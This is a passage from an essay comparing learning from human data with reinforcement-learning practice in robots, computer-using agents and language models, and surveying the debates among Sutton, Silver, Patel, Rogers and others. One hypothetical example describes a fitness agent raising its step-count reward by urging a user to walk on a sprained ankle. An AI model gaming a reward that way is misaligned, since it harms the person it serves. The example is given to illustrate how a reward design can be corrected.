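| Lifting totes with both arms | Humanoid | 78% to 99% | More than twice the throughput |
| Feeding steel rings into a machine | Humanoid | – | 42% higher throughput |

The robots had little practice. For T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, with no human corrections. For boxes, each round had 600 unaided attempts and 360 corrected ones. Throughput on boxes fell after the first round, then doubled. By comparison, DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts at its problems. Real robots can't practise on that scale, so they depend more on starting with useful skills.

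Practice can also make a robot faster than the people who taught it. In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), the main model stays frozen and a small network learns to adjust its movements during the hardest part of a task. Training penalizes the small network for departing far from the original movements, much as Diplodocus was penalized for departing from human play. After training on 15 minutes of practice data, which took two hours to collect, the robot plugged in an Ethernet cable in a median of 66 time steps, down from 228. People steering the robot remotely took 146, but remote control is slow and clumsy, so the robot may still be slower than a person using their own hands.

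Success rates can also rise for reasons unrelated to learning. During one of Humanoid's training runs, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75. But the company had been using the original, untrained version for about a tenth of the attempts, and that version's reward rose just as much. The increase came from some change in the workplace rather than from practice. Humanoid says it measured all its reported gains against an old version running at the same time, which makes them more credible than before-and-after figures.

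Humanoid's prediction that more robot time alone will make real robots fully reliable is less convincing. It is based on real training following the same curve as simulated training, which reached 100%. But the real curve covers only the early part of that range, and the simulation may leave out the rare failures that remain at 99%. Trying new movements can also damage a robot's arm, so Humanoid's robots stop and pull back when the force on a wrist gets too high.

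Each of these robots had learned from people before it practised, so none of the results shows what practice could do alone. On the available evidence, watching people contributes more to the range of things a robot can do, particularly with objects and tasks it hasn't met before, while practice contributes more to the reliability and speed that make a skill worth paying for. Humanoid did find that some of the benefit of practice carried over to other objects, as a robot that practised picking up one object also became better at picking up others.

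### Learning to use a computer

An AI agent that operates a computer looks at an image of the screen and decides where to click or what to type. Developers can train it on recordings of people's screens, mouse movements and keystrokes, or let it practise in copies of real software.

Computer-using agents can learn from watching people and from practice more easily than robots can. An agent can reproduce a person's click exactly, whereas a person's hand movements have to be translated for a robot's hand. For practice, a developer can run hundreds of virtual computers at once and reset each one after every attempt. A copy of a spreadsheet program also behaves just like the original, while a simulated shirt only approximates a real one. Live websites are harder to copy, and an untrained agent practising bank transfers on a real one could lose real money.

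Recordings of people using computers show what they did but not why. In 2025, Xinyuan Wang and colleagues published OpenCUA, an open project that recorded people doing more than 22,000 computer tasks. Training agents on the screens and actions alone worked poorly. Agents became much better when a language model wrote a plausible reason for each action and the agents learned to produce the reasons too. The language model had learned to write such explanations from human text, so that text indirectly supplied what the recordings lacked.

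Agents that use computers also suffer from compounding errors. If an agent opens the wrong menu, it sees a screen that a competent person would rarely reach, and the recordings don't show how to get back. An agent that practises reaches such screens often and can learn to recover.

Hao Bai and colleagues directly compared learning from people with learning from practice in 2024, using DigiRL, a system that operates simulated Android phones. They started with a model of 1.3 billion weights that had learned from Google's large collection of recorded phone use. The model then practised, while a language model judged from the screen whether each attempt had succeeded.

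| Training method | Success on shopping tasks |
|---|---|
| Imitating people | 17.7% |
| Imitating people, with a 17-billion-weight model | 38.5% |
| Practising and imitating its own successes | 57.8% |
| Practising with DigiRL's reinforcement learning | 67.2% |

Practice raised the small model's success rate by almost 50 percentage points, and it did much better than a model 13 times its size that was trained by imitation. A model that simply copied its own successful attempts achieved most of that gain, and DigiRL's method added another nine points.

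The result probably makes human recordings look less useful than they are. Shops redesign their websites, so some of the recorded clicks would no longer have worked, while the practising model used the current versions. That model had also learned the basics from those recordings before it began to practise. The test used short tasks with an obvious goal and a model that is tiny by current standards. Developers of the leading agents haven't published a comparable test separating the effects of recordings from those of practice.

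Recordings are likely to matter more for office work, where success is harder to judge from the screen. An agent can learn by practice how to fill in an insurance claim form, but not which odd-looking claims an experienced clerk would query. Public videos rarely show that kind of judgment. Some show software in use, and a developer could infer the clicks and keystrokes, as OpenAI did with Minecraft videos. But most skilled office work takes place on private systems, so the richest recordings would have to come from employers. These recordings would also capture passwords, private messages and customers' details, and employers would be asking employees to help train a system that might do their jobs. The recordings would show which claims the clerk queried but not why, so the agent would have to infer her reasons by comparing those claims with the ones she let through.

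## Which channel are developers and researchers betting on?

Developers have to pay for both recordings of office work and computation for practice, so their budgets give a rough idea of what they expect from each channel. Since 2024 they have put a growing share of their computation into RL. They still pay people too, probably more in total than before, but for different work.

### How developers divide their training computation

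DeepSeek has published some of the clearest figures. DeepSeek-V3, whose base model became the starting point for R1, took about 2.66 million GPU-hours of pretraining and 5,000 of post-training. In September 2025 the company disclosed that R1-Zero and R1 had together needed another 147,000. In its report on a later model, V3.2, it said post-training had cost more than 10% as much as pretraining. Elon Musk's xAI had already gone much further. When it launched Grok 4, it said it had used about as much computation for RL as for pretraining.

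| Model | Released | Computation after pretraining, relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, including R1-Zero | January 2025 | About 5.5% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | More than 10% |

The rows are only loosely comparable. DeepSeek-V3 learned part of its reasoning from the solutions of an early R1 model, which kept the compute for V3's own post-training low. GPU-hours also overstate how much arithmetic RL involves, because much of an RL run is spent generating attempts one token at a time, which uses little of the chips' capacity. xAI itself reported the Grok 4 figure.

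Still, it is fairly clear that developers are investing more in post-training, including RL. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on RL but working quickly to raise this to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Later that year, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less training computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it was getting better returns from post-training. Epoch AI expected training computation to rise again with GPT-6.

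These ratios describe finished models better than they describe research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024 and about $2 billion on running its models for users. Only a minority of the $5 billion went to the final training of released models. The rest paid for experiments and other runs, and OpenAI hasn't said how much of that was spent on RL.

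### What do developers still pay people to do?

In 2022, OpenAI used about 40 contractors to help train one of the first models to follow instructions. The contractors wrote some 13,000 example answers and ranked many more. Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 explains why written examples soon became less important. Meta had collected 27,540 answers written by people when its researchers noticed that the model's own answers were often just as good. They moved most of the effort to comparing answers, and collected more than a million comparisons.

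Laboratories have since begun to seek people with rarer skills. In September 2025, according to Business Insider, xAI laid off about 500 general annotators and said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold. The following month, Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train AI systems, said it was paying contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. That pays for roughly 17,600 hours of work a day, or about 2,200 people working eight hours each.

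Some of these specialists still write answers. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write requests and build financial models. But many now write instructions for judging answers. For example, 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations for HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI published in 2025. Each criterion is worth between minus 10 and plus 10 points. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible.

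For a question about chest pain, the doctors might give 10 points for advising an ambulance, 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and minus 8 for recommending an antacid first. An answer that advises an ambulance but recommends an antacid first, and doesn't ask how long the pain has lasted, scores 2 out of 15, or 13%. HealthBench is a test, but a developer can also use this kind of list to reward a model during training. The doctors then write the criteria once, and the model can make thousands of attempts without further input from them.

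Developers also buy RL environments, software in which a model can practise tasks and have its attempts scored. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes "an entire supply chain of companies" building them, for example to teach models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. TechCrunch reported in September 2025, citing The Information, that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year. Epoch AI interviewed people in the business and wrote in early 2026 that a task typically costs between $200 and $2,000. At those prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, but Anthropic's actual spending could be well below the amount discussed.

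Patel thinks the purchases are hard to reconcile with predictions that human-level AI is close. If models will soon learn on the job, he argues, there is no point in teaching them Excel beforehand. One answer is that a lab pays for an environment once and every user benefits, whereas a model that learns on the job has to make its beginner's mistakes in a customer's work.

Software is also taking over part of this work. DeepSeek reports that it automatically generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 tasks for V3.2. Overall, people are shifting from writing answers to setting tasks and specifying how to judge them. Each hour of human work can now support far more practice for models than before, and laboratories have responded by buying more hours, at least from specialists.

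### An era of experience?

Silver and Sutton expect AI to outgrow most of this human work. They divide the field's recent history into three periods. In the first, RL systems mastered games and other simulations but could do nothing else. In the second, developers trained models on human text, and these models were broadly useful but couldn't discover things on their own as the RL systems had. In the third, which they think is beginning, they expect agents to be broadly useful and able to make discoveries, and to generate data that will "dwarf" the human data used in today's systems.

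They argue that this requires an agent that keeps learning for months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation. It would act through computers and instruments as well as by talking to people, and would predict the consequences of its actions before choosing one. It might also stop reasoning in human language, which they think is very unlikely to be the best way to compute.

The hardest part is choosing the reward. Silver and Sutton suggest that a network could choose which measurements to reward according to what the user wants. If the user asks to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. Suppose the agent then increases her step count by urging her to walk on a sprained ankle. She complains, and the network gives steps less weight. A little feedback from her can therefore guide a great deal of learning from measurements. A person still controls the goal,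 so this is less of a break with human feedback than the title of their essay implies, although she judges the results of the advice rather than the advice itself.

They support the case with a thought experiment. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world, and AI would have to do the same. This is a good argument that text alone isn't enough. But the physicists who overthrew Newton's mechanics had studied it first, so the history also shows how much discoverers gain from other people's work.

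A more practical difficulty is that results can take months to arrive. If an agent tries out health advice and waits three months for each result, it gets four rewards a year from each person. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts at its problems, and the health agent would need more than 1.3 million people to collect as many rewards in a year. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that waiting for real-world results limits this kind of learning, as in drug trials, and suggest that this may slow AI's self-improvement. It is also a reason to doubt that experience will soon replace human data in medicine. The problem hardly arises in programming, where a test takes seconds.

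### The bitter lesson and its loophole

Sutton's confidence in experience comes partly from the history of AI research. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. A researcher with a fixed amount of computation can improve a system only by adding knowledge, but far more computation becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical project.

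Sutton gives four examples of built-in human knowledge that helped at first and later held progress back. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers gave up hand-designed descriptions of edges and shapes. Sutton concludes that researchers should build systems that can discover as people do, rather than build in what people have already discovered.

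Language models only partly fit this history. They improve with more computation, and developers don't write grammar rules into them, but they contain an enormous amount of what people have discovered. Anna Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, asks whose knowledge the lesson is about. Sutton warned researchers against building in their own knowledge, but his warning didn't rule out training on knowledge from other people.

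Rogers, of the IT University of Copenhagen, thinks the comparison with games misled people. A program can generate as many games of Go as its developers can afford, all equally accurate, and can choose which positions to study. But people have to write texts, and the quality of a text depends on what its writer had to gain from writing it well. *The human knowledge loophole* also describes developers who choose training data by how much it improves particular test scores. She sees this as a return to the 1980s practice of writing rules by hand, with hundreds of examples in place of each rule. This covers common cases, but nobody knows which rare ones are missing.

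She doesn't think synthetic text solves the problem. She thinks it can improve form, for instance by showing a model many examples of summaries, but people have to supply the facts. That is true of anything a model would have to go and find out, such as this year's tax rules or what a new slang word means, but not of mathematics or code. When AlphaProof found a proof and Lean accepted it, the proof was new content that no person had written. Much of language therefore lacks a source of data that doesn't depend on people, but some of its most valuable uses have something close to one.

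Rogers's second objection is that if a customer service chatbot learned from its mistakes, customers would suffer the consequences. This objection also applies to Silver and Sutton's programme. She prefers to improve the supply of human knowledge by tracing which contributions a model relied on and rewarding the people who made them. She also cites the view of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that current RL takes more hand-crafting than pretraining did. The trade in environments and criteria supports his view. If the bitter lesson applies to language models, it may apply first to the thousands of tasks that developers are now paying people to design.

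### Is human text a head start or a trap?

Even someone who expects experience to win eventually could start from a model trained on text. In *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), Patel asked Sutton why RL on top of a language model was the wrong approach. Sutton answered that a language model has no goal and gets no feedback from the world, so nothing makes one response right and another wrong. He said prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, so it can't exist without a truth to compare it with.

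The results of RL count against this argument. R1-Zero's base model had no goal in Sutton's sense, but it could already solve some AIME problems. DeepSeek then added a program that marked its answers right or wrong, and enough were right for RL to work. A system can evidently acquire useful prior knowledge before it has a goal.

Sutton treats mathematics as a special case because finding a proof means working out the consequences of assumptions, while facts about the physical world have to be learned by acting in it. But human recordings also gave robots a head start with physical objects, and practice then made some of those robots faster and more reliable. Patel was asking about this combination of human recordings and practice.

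Sutton argues more broadly that starting with human knowledge need not be harmful but in practice "has always turned out to be bad", because researchers get attached to it. "Always" is too strong, since human games helped greatly in StarCraft, and one of the researchers who first obtained Minecraft diamonds without human recordings later went back to using such recordings. Go is Sutton's best example, because AlphaGo Zero did at least as well without human games.

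In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel replied that imitation and RL aren't really different kinds of learning. He describes predicting the next token as RL with an attempt one token long, in which the model guesses and gets a reward for how well it predicted what a person wrote. The mathematics partly supports him. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the person's actual next token. If RL gives a reward of 1 for guessing it, the average reward is p, so training moves the weights in the direction that raises p fastest, written ∇p. Pretraining raises log p, and its direction is

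∇ log p = ∇p / p

The pretraining step and the step from the model's own trials point in the same direction, but the pretraining step is larger by a factor of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives the right token. If that probability is one in a thousand, the pretraining step is a thousand times larger. This is another way to see why an untrained model learns so much faster from text than from its own trials.

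Sutton's remaining objection is that a model's prediction doesn't affect which word comes next, because the text is already written. An agent that acts can find out what happens if it does something else. Patel accepts this difference, and also that training on one reward per long attempt wastes most of what an agent could observe. But he thinks the useful question is whether imitating people helps a model learn from the world later, and he is confident that it does.

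Patel uses Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels to explain why something can be useful but temporary. Societies could not have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels, even though coal would eventually run out. Sutskever said in November 2025 that AI was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research. He expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference, but not to transform what AI can do.

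Andrej Karpathy defends pretraining on different grounds. According to the summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he thinks animals don't learn from scratch by trial and error, because much of the learning has already happened through evolution. Andrew, in *The Bitter Lesson’s Bitter Lesson*, similarly argues that a developer who discards what was learned through evolution and culture must use computation to learn it again. Patel objected that evolution passes on a way of learning more than it passes on knowledge, since a genome holds only about 3 gigabytes. The weights of the largest K2-Horizon model are more than 250 times as large. A baby's genome therefore can't contain anything like the facts in a language model, though it could contain a much better way of acquiring them.

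Karpathy isn't enthusiastic about RL either. Patel's introduction to *Andrej Karpathy*, an October 2025 interview, summarizes his view as that RL is terrible but everything else is much worse. In a comment Willison quoted in April 2026, Karpathy said models had improved dramatically at programming and at finding security flaws because programs can check the results and businesses will pay well for them, so laboratories assign most of their staff to these fields. Investment in RL therefore partly reflects expected demand from customers, and doesn't necessarily mean that laboratories expect RL to work equally well for writing.

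### Two companies that want to do without human data

In January 2026, Silver became a director of Ineffable Intelligence in London after leaving Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, he sees language models as fundamentally limited because they rest on human knowledge. He wants a system that keeps learning and "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge".

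Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026, in Europe's largest seed round (a new company's first large investment). Three of the six people it later hired as cofounders had worked on AlphaStar, the StarCraft system that depended heavily on human games, so they know well how hard exploration can be without human examples.

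The sum is large for a new company, but it is only about as much as Anthropic's leaders reportedly discussed spending on environments in a year. When Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply its computing in June, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Ineffable as having "no product".

Sutton has founded a smaller venture, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes their aim as agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They call synthetic data "a big mistake" because they believe the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be approximate and need constant updating. Their objection would also rule out much of the simulated practice that robots and game-playing agents rely on. Sutton puts language models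 at roughly a quarter of intelligence, without saying how to measure that.

Their target is a system with a trillion weights that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much as a human brain uses. Even at four bits each, a trillion weights fill 500 gigabytes. Holding them in memory takes at least seven of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, which together draw up to 4,900 watts. Reaching the target therefore requires either new hardware or a network that uses only a small part of itself at a time, as well as new learning methods.

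The founders have earlier research to build on. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy fell from as high as 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, because the networks gradually lost their ability to learn. An algorithm called continual backpropagation prevented the decline by constantly resetting a few of the least-used units to random values. Sutton says the same ideas can completely cure the separate problem of networks forgetting what they learned earlier.

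As of early October 2026, neither company appears to have published a technical result of its own. Their funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but so far it provides no evidence that a general system can work without human data.

### A technology for using what other people know

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), four researchers from political science, psychology, statistics and sociology, come closest to a pure social-channel view. They doubt that language models are agents at all, and in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* they compare large models to writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies. A market price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know without any of them having to explain it, and large models do something similar for text and pictures. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing indirectly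 with thousands of earlier applicants and with the people who rated the chatbot's answers.

If models are like summaries, they should be least accurate in situations that are rare in their training data or entirely new, because a summary is most accurate where the original material is plentiful. Farrell and colleagues also think scaling won't turn large models into intelligent agents, because agents act on the world, revise their beliefs about it and set themselves new goals, while models "simply sample and generate text and images".

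That description was already incomplete when Farrell and colleagues published it in March 2025, two months after R1. A model trained against a proof checker still generates text, but the training has made it more likely to generate valid proofs. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is even harder to reconcile with the prediction, because that test uses games that are new to the player. Farrell and colleagues could answer that people wrote the checkers and that the models still have no goals of their own. They also allow that other kinds of AI system may one day have the abilities they describe. Their account still explains well where most of a model's knowledge comes from.

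Alison Gopnik and her co-authors add that imitation would be pointless without innovation, because there would be nothing new to copy. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has considered whether AI could both imitate and innovate. In *Joseph Henrich* (2025), Patel suggested to him that AI systems might surpass people as cultural learners by as much as people surpass other primates, because they can copy everything they know, share it without words, and run as any number of instances. Henrich agreed that AI has great potential for "expanding the collective brain", his term for a population that shares ideas, but said he had no strong opinions about how far it would go.

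His doubts concern where new ideas would come from. Many innovations began as mistakes, when someone copied a technique badly and got something better. Others came from chance meetings. He described a study of Silicon Valley in which companies cited one another's patents more often if their employees went to the same coffee shops. Wars, epidemics and bad weather also force people to try new things. A population of identical AI systems that copied perfectly and were never surprised might lose all these sources of variety.

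Developers can restore some of the variety. They can train models from different starting weights, sample unusual answers on purpose, or run many versions of a team of agents and keep the best. Choosing the best is the difficult step. A program can pick the fastest chip design, but Henrich's favourite examples of innovation are institutions, such as new rules about marriage or a belief in gods who punish cheats. He thinks these spread because they changed how whole societies worked, and those effects took centuries to appear. AI can copy and vary ideas easily, but nobody has a quick way to test whether an institution is good. For now, Henrich is most interested in AI that helps groups of people solve problems, partly because people have things they want to invent.

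### Which of these disagreements could evidence settle?

Sutton disagrees with Henrich's followers about how much human intelligence depends on learning from other people. He told Patel that there is no basic animal learning process called imitation, and that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He accepts Henrich's account of how people learn to hunt seals, but calls such learning a small addition to trial and error. He may well be right about a baby's first months. But the addition is a large one, even if it came late in evolution. Toddlers copied demonstrated solutions far better than chimpanzees did, and stranded explorers died in places where local families thrived.

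Patel and Sutton disagree less about the future than their argument suggests. Patel thinks researchers will probably find a method that can start without human knowledge, and that it will probably outperform every earlier system. He differs from Sutton on the order of events, expecting that language models could reach human-level AI first and then help build the systems Sutton has in mind. Developers could test part of this now by giving two systems the same amount of computation, one starting from human text and the other from random weights, and seeing whether the second catches up on tasks outside games. Failure at today's scale wouldn't rule out success with a hundred times more computation, though.

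Other disputes are mostly about what to call things. In his summary of Sutton's position, Patel describes RL environments as "human furnished playgrounds" and counts even training with verifiable rewards as learning from human data. Yet Silver and Sutton's essay presents DeepSeek's RL as a success for data that a system generates itself. Everyone in this dispute agrees that people chose the problems and wrote the checker, and that the model found the solutions. They differ on whether to credit people for setting the problems or experience for producing the solutions.

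The argument about whether language models have a "world model" is similar. Sutton says they can predict only what a person would say, whereas a world model predicts what will happen. Patel answers that he is interested in what a system can do, however it learned. The two could agree on every test result and still use the term differently. Patel also mentions a version of the question that experiments could help answer, whether a model trained only on text from before 1900 could come up with relativity. Developers could train such a model, but far less text survives from before 1900 than they use today, so a failure might only show that the model had too little training data.
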